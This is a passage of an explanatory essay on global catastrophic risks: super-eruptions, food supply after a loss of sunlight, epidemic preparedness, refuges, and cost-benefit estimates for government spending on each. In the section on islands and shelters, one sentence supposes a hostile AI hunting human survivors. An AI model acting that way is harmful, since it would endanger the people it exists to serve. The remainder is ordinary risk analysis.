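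Cooling does not rise in proportion to the size of an eruption, partly because some magma contains much less sulphur than other magma. Extra sulphur also has less and less effect, because the droplets it forms merge when crowded, and larger droplets reflect less sunlight per tonne and fall sooner. Nobody knows how large the droplets from the Toba eruption were, so models of its cooling disagree widely.

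Besides lower temperatures, Jehn and colleagues expect droughts, floods and frosts to threaten food supplies, along with disruption of the monsoons that water crops in Africa and Asia.

### What Tambora and Toba did

Tambora, also in Indonesia, erupted in 1815 with a magnitude of about 7 and killed tens of thousands of people on nearby islands. Its sulphur cooled the planet, and Mani and colleagues describe widespread frosts in the northern hemisphere and crop failures across Europe. Fish catches also fell in many regions. Jehn and colleagues credit imports from Russia with averting famine in Europe, so the outcome depended on another country having spare food and being willing to sell it.

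The world had about a billion people when Tambora erupted, so the usual threshold for a global catastrophe would have been 100 million deaths, and the eruption killed far fewer. If a similar eruption happened today, the world would have far more food and faster transport, but many more people would depend on food from other countries.

Toba, the largest known eruption of the last 100,000 years, had a magnitude of about 9.1. Sparks reports an expert estimate that it cooled the world by 3 to 5°C for several years, and notes that some researchers believe it nearly wiped out humanity. Evidence from India and eastern Africa counts against that claim. *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago* (Clarkson, Harris and colleagues, 2020) found that people lived in the region both before and after the eruption. *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact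 of the 74-ka Toba eruption* used records from eastern Africa detailed enough to show changes within a single year. These records suggest modest cooling there and a severe drought that lasted less than two years.

Some evidence still fits a local disaster. *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* reports a gap in human traces in south-eastern Arabia between 80,000 and 60,000 years ago, and suggests that Toba may have killed the people there. But the gap seems to begin about 6,000 years before the eruption, so something else probably contributed. It is also unclear how much of Toba's output came at once. *Marine records reveal multiple phases of Toba’s last volcanic activity* argues that the main phase probably involved six eruptions over about 10,000 years. If the same sulphur was spread over several eruptions, the cooling after each would have been milder.

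If super-eruptions happen every 17,000 years, humans have lived through about 12 of them in 200,000 years. Their survival fits the low bound on natural extinction risk, though they were foragers who didn't depend on harvests. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance of existential catastrophe from supervolcanoes in the next century implies that about one super-eruption in 60 would cause such a catastrophe, but nobody can check that fraction against past cases.

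A critic of the forum post *Supervolcanoes tail risk has been exaggerated* argues that an eruption would never be the sole cause of human extinction, but could more plausibly contribute to it by leaving humanity too weak to survive a later war or other disaster.

### Smaller eruptions in the wrong place

Mani and colleagues identify seven "pinch points", where important infrastructure lies close enough to volcanoes for even a moderate eruption to disrupt it. These include the Strait of Malacca, which carries 40% of global trade, and northern Taiwan, home of the company that makes over 90% of the most advanced computer chips.

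In 2010, ash from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull closed European airspace and cost the world economy about $5 billion. Pinatubo's eruption was 100 times larger but cost about $740 million in 2021 money. Mani and colleagues also cite a model in which a VEI 6 eruption of Mount Rainier, near Seattle, costs up to $7.63 trillion in lost output over five years. In the same model, an eruption of Mount Merapi in Indonesia costs $2.51 trillion from closed airspace alone.

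Eruptions of about that size are likely this century, though probably not at either of these volcanoes. The losses would fall far short of a global catastrophe. If the world produces about $100 trillion a year, the Rainier estimate is roughly 1.5% of five years' output. An eruption like this would kill hundreds of millions of people only if it set off something worse, such as a long breakdown in food trade.

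Undersea cables are another weak point, because they carry more than 99% of the world's digital traffic. Clare, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Volcanic eruptions and the global subsea telecommunications network*, found at least 11 eruptions since the 1850s that damaged cables or cut off access to them. Eight of these disconnected an island or region by disabling its only cable. When the Hunga volcano erupted in Tonga in 2022, volcanic debris flowed along the seafloor at up to 122 kilometres an hour and cut the country's one international cable. Payments from people abroad, which make up about 40% of Tonga's national income, stopped.

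Eruption size was also a poor guide to cable damage. In 2015 an underwater volcano near Grenada damaged two cables during an eruption that rated 0 on the explosivity scale. These failures were disasters for small islands but had little effect on other countries. A wider outage would require damage somewhere like the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, where at least 17 cables run close together. An earthquake cut nine cables there in 2006, and 11 ships took 49 days to repair them. Laying new cables along other routes would protect against earthquakes and sabotage as well as volcanoes.

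### Finding and watching dangerous volcanoes

Geologists don't know which volcanoes caused most of the large eruptions recorded in ice cores. In a thread copied on Upcarta, a co-author of the *Nature* article suggests tracing these eruptions by drilling into the seabed, where layers of ash survive. Finding their sources would show which volcanoes to watch and help establish how often large eruptions happen.

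Most volcanoes have no monitoring. Over 90% of those capable of the largest eruptions go more than a century between eruptions, as Jehn and colleagues point out, so people nearby may have no memory of the danger. Instruments on the ground can detect small earthquakes, swelling and escaping gas. Satellites can monitor volcanoes that have no ground instruments.

Researchers can also map magma. In January 2025 the US Geological Survey published a three-dimensional map of the magma beneath Yellowstone (McGuire, 2026, *Yellowstone eruption*). The researchers measured how well the rock conducts electricity, because molten rock can be up to a thousand times more conductive than solid rock. Earlier estimates had put the volume of molten rock there at less than 1,000 cubic kilometres. According to Rougier and colleagues, the molten rock is spread through a mostly solid mush, so a single eruption could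 not release it all.

Even good monitoring gives limited warning. Sparks writes that scientists can't anticipate an eruption more than a few weeks or months ahead. AI may help by finding patterns in earthquake and satellite data, and researchers have trained software to recognise warning signs at individual volcanoes. But there are almost no examples of very large eruptions to train it on. At Rougier and colleagues' rates, only about 11 eruptions of magnitude 4.5 or more would have happened in the last 50 years, and the most recent magnitude 7 eruption, Tambora, happened before modern instruments existed. Software trained on smaller eruptions might detect that a volcano is becoming active but be unable to predict how large the eruption will be.

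A few weeks is enough to evacuate people if officials have a plan and residents trust them. But volcanoes often show signs of unrest without erupting, and each unnecessary evacuation makes the next one harder. Evacuation also does not prevent the cooling that an eruption can cause, which could harm people thousands of kilometres away.

Rougier and colleagues cite a 2015 assessment that a global monitoring system would bring benefits worth at least ten times its cost. That assessment used older estimates of how often super-eruptions happen. The newer estimate is at least 2.6 times as high, which would raise the benefit of preparing for them in proportion. Most of the benefit depends on governments acting on the warnings.

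### Proposals to cool magma or warm the planet

Some researchers want to look for ways to prevent an eruption. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory studied a plan to pump water through hot rock around Yellowstone's magma and use the heat to generate electricity, at an estimated cost of $3.5 billion. The main difficulty is the amount of heat, since solidifying 1,000 billion tonnes of magma means removing roughly 3 × 10²⁰ joules. A plant that removed 10 gigawatts, about the heat output of three large nuclear reactors, would need about 1,000 years. Partial cooling might be enough, but nobody knows how much would make an eruption impossible. The project would also protect against only one volcano, and the next super-eruption may come from another.

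Drilling in the wrong place could cause the eruption it was meant to prevent, by cracking the rock above the magma or releasing pressure suddenly. Cassidy and Mani (2022) reply in *Huge volcanic eruptions* that geothermal projects have already drilled into magma with little collateral damage. At the time, researchers planned to drill into a magma pocket at Krafla in Iceland. Such work shows that people can reach magma safely in some places, but not that they can control a chamber large enough for a super-eruption.

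Other proposals would counter the cooling after an eruption. Willis and colleagues list giant tents in the stratosphere to contain the erupted material, flying robots to suck up ash and sulphur dioxide, and powerful greenhouse gases to warm the planet. They describe all of these as theoretical and untested. The gases might be the easiest to deploy, but they stay in the atmosphere for a long time, while the volcanic droplets fall out within a few years, so people could escape a brief cold spell and then face long-lasting extra warming. The gases also would not restore the sunlight or rain that crops need.

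Mani defends research into such ideas in *Risk of volcano catastrophe 'a roll of the dice,' say experts* (2022), arguing that deflecting asteroids once seemed just as inconceivable. That is a fair reason for small studies and computer models. But NASA could test deflection on an asteroid that threatened nobody, while a test on a large volcano could endanger everyone nearby. Willis and colleagues conclude that there is currently no credible way to prevent a super-eruption.

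Super-eruptions are about 35 times as frequent as impacts by asteroids at least 1 kilometre wide. Astronomers have found all but about 5.4% of these asteroids, and super-eruptions are about 650 times as frequent as impacts by the undiscovered ones. The two events may not do equal harm, and either might kill fewer than 10% of humanity. Surveys have removed most of the estimated asteroid risk, but a complete list of dangerous volcanoes would not make any of them less likely to erupt, so the benefit would come from preparing for an eruption. Because the droplets that block sunlight take weeks or months to spread, governments would have some time to secure food before harvests failed, provided they had already planned how to keep trade open and how to produce food with less sunlight.

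## Protecting people whatever the cause, and dividing the money

A plan for producing food in cold, dim weather would help whether a volcano, an asteroid impact or smoke from burning cities had blocked the sun. Wescombe, Garcia Martínez and colleagues group these disasters together in *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures* because each could cause shortages too large for governments and companies to handle. Similarly, a well-fitted mask filters out a virus whether it came from an animal, a laboratory accident or an attack.

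When several hazards kill people in the same way, general protection tends to be better value than a control on one hazard. As an invented example, suppose five hazards each cause an average of 1,000 famine deaths a year. Halving one hazard saves 500 lives a year, while a food plan that prevents 20% of the deaths from all five saves 1,000. But if one hazard causes 4,600 of the 5,000 deaths, halving it saves 2,300, and the food plan still saves only 1,000. Preventing a disaster also prevents harm that a food plan can't, such as deaths from nuclear explosions.

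### Producing food with little sunlight

*Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) models food supplies after a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia. The model assumes a plausible worst case in which burning cities put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. By the end of the second year, farmland would be 16°C colder on average, with 85% less sunlight and 68% less rain or snow. Soot rises higher than volcanic droplets and could keep the weather cold for 10 to 15 years, so a comparable eruption would cause a shorter crisis.

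People would first live on stored food. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2014 estimate that world stocks would last about six months. Some countries have much more. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (Richards, 2025) calculates that US stocks would last 21 to 22 months at their lowest point, in September, and almost 70 months in December, after the main harvests. The US figures assume that people eat 2,100 kilocalories a day, waste much less, and stop using edible crops for animal feed and fuel.

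*For Europe, food security becomes national security* (Tellyn, 2026) reports that European countries are building up their food supplies in response to cyberattacks, extreme weather warnings and the wars in Ukraine and Iran. In November 2026, a Swedish supermarket threw away its frozen food after hackers raised the temperature in its freezers to 50°C. Supplies meant for that kind of disruption are unlikely to last through a nuclear winter.

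The quickest way to get more food from a harvest is to stop feeding it to animals. Animal feed takes 36% of the calories in the world's crops, and biofuels and other uses take another 9%. García Martínez and colleagues report that people would get about 70% more calories if they ate all of these crops. In the worst nuclear winter, Argentina could not feed its population without changing its meat and biofuel industries, but it could feed almost four times its population if people ate the crops instead. Many countries' laws require a fixed amount of biofuel whatever the harvest, so governments could prepare by changing these laws to let the requirements lapse in a crisis.

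Other food sources would take longer to build up:

| Source | What it might supply | Time needed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-tolerant crops, grown in the tropics | A harvest of 17% of normal in the coldest year, instead of 11% | About 10 months | Seeds, fertiliser and farmers' experience |
| Seaweed | The equivalent of 45% of world food demand, as food, animal feed and fuel | 9 to 14 months | Building the farms |
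| Sugar made from wood | About three months' food for the United States | About a year | Converting paper mills and breweries |
| Bacteria that feed on natural gas | All the protein the world needs | 2.5 to 4.5 years | Building the factories |

The crop figures come from Rivers and colleagues, the sugar estimate from Richards, and the seaweed estimate from *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War* (2024). Rivers and colleagues limit seaweed to 10% of people's calories because it is hard to digest and contains a lot of iodine. They also calculate that building the farms would take about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day, roughly 300 times as much as the industry made in 2016.

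Factories already grow the bacteria for animal feed. *Methane Single Cell Protein* gives an expected retail price of $3 to $5 per dry kilogram. Richards estimates that feeding the whole US population this way would take about 16% of the country's yearly natural gas production, 6% of its electricity and $530 billion worth of factories. Growing crops under lamps instead would take almost seven times the electricity the country generates. But the bacteria do not provide complete nutrition, and the world's six months of food stocks would run out long before most of the factories were ready, so the quicker sources would have to fill the gap.

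### Whether countries would share food

Rivers and colleagues calculated the share of humanity that could get 2,100 kilocalories a day in the worst month, if everyone else got nothing:

| Measures | No food trade between countries | Food trade continues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | – |
| Less waste, with some feed and fuel crops going to people | 29% | 52% |
| The same, plus rationing and people's needs before animals' | 51% | 69% |
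| The same, plus the new food sources | 68% | 109% |

With every measure in place, the world could feed everyone if trade continued, but the end of trade would leave about 2.6 billion people without food. Even the estimate that 68% of people would still be fed is optimistic, because the model leaves out damaged infrastructure, continued fighting and economic collapse.

Food trade might well fail. Countries banned food exports in 2007–08, 2020 and 2022, when the shortages were tiny by comparison. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, modelled a smaller nuclear war, between India and Pakistan, that produced 37 million tonnes of soot. In the model, most countries lost 50 to 100% of their food imports. Australia was the only major wheat exporter left, so an Australian export ban would have practically ended the world's wheat trade. The model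 assumes that a country whose harvest falls by 30% cuts its exports by 30%, but a frightened government might stop exports entirely.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited nuclear exchange could overwhelm governments just when people most needed them. Britain in the Second World War is a more hopeful precedent. It changed what its farmers grew and rationed food, and its poorest people ate better than before. But Britain had a working government and could still import food. Rivers and colleagues suggest that countries confident of producing enough food would be more willing to export it, so preparing new food sources could also help keep trade going.

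A food plan for dim sunlight does not cover every food crisis. If a solar storm, a cyberattack or an extreme pandemic shut down industry worldwide, farms would lose fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. García Martínez and colleagues cite estimates that yields of staple crops would fall by 35 to 48%. Factories that turn gas or wood into food would stop too. Preparing for that crisis would mean having backup power and ways to farm by hand.

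### Epidemics, natural or engineered

Finding an outbreak early is most useful when the disease spreads fast. If cases double every four days, finding the outbreak when 1 person in 10,000 has caught the disease, instead of 1 in 100, gives officials about 27 extra days (4 × log₂ 100).

Reading the genetic material in sewage can reveal an unfamiliar disease. Software can flag any genetic sequence that keeps becoming more common, even if nobody has seen it before. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* (Shulman and Thornley, 2025) lists a proposed network for this, the Nucleic Acid Observatory, among the measures the US government could fund. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers in San Diego found new variants in sewage up to 14 days before they appeared in patients' samples. US health officials have also tested wastewater from aircraft.

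The San Diego researchers knew which virus they were looking for. An unknown virus is harder to detect because it makes up so little of the genetic material in sewage. If 1 fragment in 10 million came from the virus, a laboratory would have to read a billion fragments to see it about 100 times. Officials would then have to decide whether to act on a signal from sewage before any doctor had reported an unusual patient.

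Masks can help from the start of an outbreak. A US-certified N95 mask must filter out at least 95% of test particles, but air also leaks around the edges, so US workplace regulators assume that even a well-fitted mask reduces the particles a wearer breathes in only tenfold. Reusable rubber respirators with replaceable filters last much longer, which makes them easier to stockpile. Workers who keep power, water, food and hospitals running are probably the most important people to equip, because a breakdown in those services could kill people who never catch the disease. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) suggests a cheap way to rehearse this, in which governments pay people or companies to avoid catching flu for a year while they keep essential services going.

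Cleaner indoor air protects people who forget their masks or refuse to wear them. Buildings can bring in more outdoor air, filter the air inside, or use ultraviolet light to disable germs. Far-ultraviolet lamps emit light at about 222 nanometres, which barely penetrates living skin, so people can stay in the room. In 2022, British researchers tested five of these lamps in a room-sized chamber. The lamps cut the level of live airborne bacteria by about 98% while the researchers kept spraying in more.

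A standard model of airborne infection shows what cleaner air could achieve:

P = 1 − e^(−k/Q)

P is a person's chance of infection, Q is the flow of clean air, and k depends on how infectious the other people are and how long everyone stays. If P is 20% and lamps have the same effect as multiplying Q by six, P falls to about 4%. The model assumes that the air in the room mixes well, so it is of little use for estimating the risk when two people talk face to face. A chamber test also doesn't show how many infections the lamps would prevent in schools and offices. The lamps produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs, so rooms still need ventilation.

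These measures work best together. An epidemic shrinks once each infected person infects, on average, fewer than one other. Suppose each infects three, and masks, cleaner air and fewer meetings each cut transmission by 40%. One measure brings the number down to 1.8, two bring it to 1.1, and all three bring it to 0.65. Someone who tested each measure alone would see the epidemic keep growing and might wrongly conclude that none was worth funding.

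Vaccines take longer. Britain approved a COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder, wants to cut this to 100 days. If cases doubled every four days and nothing slowed them, one case would become 33 million in 100 days, so people would need masks and clean air to slow the disease even if a vaccine arrived that quickly.

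Researchers can save time by developing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses and adapting them later. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) explains that AI could also help people understand a new virus and design a vaccine. Companies would still have to test and manufacture the vaccine. Relying on vaccines alone is risky because an attacker might try to get around a particular one, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie favour tests and treatments that work against many diseases.

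### Islands and shelters

If everything else failed, people might survive in a refuge and rebuild. Islands can work as refuges from disease if they close their borders in time. In 1918 American Samoa kept ships away and reported no deaths from the influenza pandemic, while nearby Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people.

Some islands could also survive a loss of sunlight. García Martínez and colleagues report that New Zealand and Australia might feed their populations through the worst nuclear winter while still feeding crops to animals. But New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and would need imported fuel to harvest and move food. Refugees would also need food, and *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* leaves that question to further research.

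Even a perfect refuge in New Zealand would save only about 5 million people, or 0.06% of humanity. A purpose-built shelter would save far fewer. Its occupants would need enough supplies to last until the danger passed, which could take more than a decade in a nuclear winter. Afterwards they would need seeds, tools, medicines, written knowledge, and enough people with the right skills to farm and raise children. A refuge would probably give little protection against a hostile AI looking for survivors.

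The value of a shelter therefore depends almost entirely on whether future generations count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shelter for 1,000 people costs $1.65 billion and that there is a 0.1% chance of a disaster that kills everyone outside. If the disaster happens, the occupants have a 50% chance of surviving it, and if they survive, a 50% chance of rebuilding. The shelter saves 0.5 lives on average, at $3.3 billion per life, which is terrible value if only people alive today count. But it also lowers the chance of extinction by 0.025 percentage points.

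Shulman and Thornley think governments should spend only as much on refuges as citizens are willing to pay. If Americans would pay an average of $5 each per year, the US government could spend $1.65 billion a year.

### How a government might justify the cost

Governments spend unevenly on these risks. NASA's planetary defence budget has recently been about $300 million a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie put US federal spending on health security at almost $13 billion in 2017, while Shulman and Thornley give about $3 billion for biosecurity in 2019. The gap probably reflects different definitions. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* says that only a small share of health security money goes to projects against the worst biological disasters. In 2017 the office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year.

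These totals don't show where more money would do the most good. For that, an analyst needs to estimate what the next dollar would achieve:

deaths averted per dollar = yearly chance × deaths × share prevented × years of protection / cost

Shulman and Thornley apply the US government's usual method of cost-benefit analysis to a $400 billion, ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a catastrophe as at least 5 billion deaths and assume that the programme cuts its chance by 0.1 percentage points. That saves an average of 181,500 American lives. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They assume that the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion, still more than the programme costs.

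The 0.1-point reduction in risk is a judgement, though, and the programme fails if the true figure is below about 0.06. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 is more reasonable. They convert Ord's estimates into a 1.85% chance of catastrophe per decade, so the programme has to remove only about a twentieth of the risk to achieve the 0.1-point reduction. If the risk were a tenth as high, the programme would have to remove more than half of it.

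### A worked example

Consider a smaller programme to prepare for a loss of sunlight. These are the inputs:

- **Cost:** $300 million, the top of the range that Rivers and colleagues give for research and pilot plants. Assume the results stay useful for 20 years.
- **Super-eruption:** a 1 in 17,000 chance per year, with 800 million deaths if nobody prepares. The death toll is an assumption.
- **Nuclear winter:** a 1 in 1,000 chance per year, with 2 billion deaths from famine. This follows if the yearly chance of nuclear war is 1%, as Rivers and colleagues report, and one war in ten causes a severe winter. The one in ten and the death toll are assumptions.
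- **Share of deaths prevented:** 1%, also an assumption.

The programme saves 9,400 lives on average from eruptions (800 million × 20/17,000 × 1%), at about $32,000 each. Because the same protection also works in a nuclear winter, it saves another 400,000 lives on average (2 billion × 20/1,000 × 1%) at no extra cost, bringing the average down to about $730 per life.

The share of deaths prevented is the least certain input, because it depends on whether governments would cooperate and factories would still run:

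| Share of deaths prevented | Cost per life, eruptions only | Cost per life, eruptions and nuclear winter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3,200 | $73 |
| 1% | $32,000 | $730 |
| 0.1% | $320,000 | $7,300 |
| 0.01% | $3.2 million | $73,000 |

The cost per life varies a thousandfold within each column, but every figure is below $7 million. A government could reasonably fund the programme without settling the argument about cooperation, unless it thought preparation would achieve almost nothing. The calculation leaves out the far larger cost of building farms and factories after a disaster, which governments would pay only if one happened.

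The same method gives a rough comparison with two other programmes:

| Programme | Cost | Average lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing food for a loss of sunlight | $300 million once | 409,000 over 20 years | $730 |
| Bringing health systems up to international standards | $2.5 billion a year | 500,000 a year | $5,000 |
| Finding more asteroids | $1.2 billion once | 2,000 over 50 years | $590,000 |

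The health figures combine Millett and Snyder-Beattie's cost, their assumption that better health systems would prevent 20% of deaths, and Madhav and colleagues' average of 2.5 million deaths a year from natural respiratory pandemics. Deliberate epidemics add very little, since Righetti's model implies roughly 8,000 deaths a year on average. Counting only those deaths would put the cost at about $1.6 million per life saved. Stronger health systems are therefore easy to justify even to a government that doubts anyone will ever release an engineered virus.

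A sensible budget funds the top-ranked measure only until the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Once researchers have built the pilot plants, another $300 million for the same work would achieve much less. Measures can also reduce each other's value. Shulman and Thornley give an example in which safer research and an early-warning network would each cut a 1% risk by 0.5 percentage points alone, but by only 0.75 points together, because whichever comes second has less risk left to remove.

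### If future generations count

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated what it would cost to save a year of life by reducing the risk of extinction from disease. They assumed that $250 billion spent over a century would cut this risk by 1%, and that extinction would cost humanity about 10 million billion years of life. They used three estimates of the risk:

| Basis for the estimate | Chance of extinction per century | Cost per year of life, counting future generations equally | Cost with a 5% yearly discount |
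|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of conference participants | 0.05% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Accidents and misuse in virus research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Trends in past attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

If future people count equally, the spending looks like excellent value on every estimate. With discounting, it is good value only if the survey is right, since rich countries usually consider it reasonable to spend up to $100,000 per year of healthy life. The survey was informal, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie call its answers subjective and probably unreliable.

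Discounting makes such a difference because it compounds. At 3% a year, a life saved in 100 years counts for about 5% of a life saved now. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) uses a rate of zero in its main calculation, on the grounds that people's lives matter equally whenever they live. Even without discounting, the number of future lives is uncertain. In Thorstad's simplest model, a constant risk of 1 in 6 per century gives humanity an expected future of five centuries. For 10 billion people, that is 5 trillion years of life, or 1/2,000 of what Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed. Their survey-based cost would then rise to between $250 and $10,000 per year of life, which is still good value but no longer exceptional.

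Counting future generations also changes the order of priorities. Refuges move from near the bottom of the list to near the top. Measures against nuclear war become a lower priority relative to those against AI and engineered pandemics, because Ord thinks a nuclear war is much more likely to kill billions than to end humanity's prospects permanently.

### When a small natural risk is worth the money

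The asteroid search is the most expensive way to save a life in the comparison above. Its $1.2 billion cost is NASA's 2022 commitment for the NEO Surveyor telescope. The estimate assumes that astronomers meet the target of finding 90% of 140-metre asteroids and find half of the undiscovered 1-kilometre ones. It also assumes that a 140-metre asteroid would kill 100,000 people on average if it hit, that a 1-kilometre one would kill 800 million, and that people can deflect whatever the search finds or evacuate in time.

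At $590,000 per life saved, the search still costs less than a tenth of what the US government would pay to prevent a death on the roads. But the government might not think the search worth funding if it counted only American lives. Americans are about 4% of humanity, so the cost per American life saved is around $14 million, which is above the Department of Transportation's main value for preventing a death, $11.8 million. Sharing the cost with other countries would solve that problem.

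The cost per life also doesn't reflect that the search has a proven record, while nobody has ever fed a country through a nuclear winter. The food programme would still be better value as long as it prevented at least about 1 in 80,000 deaths, but a government that can afford both doesn't have to choose. It can also move money to other risks once the search is nearly complete.
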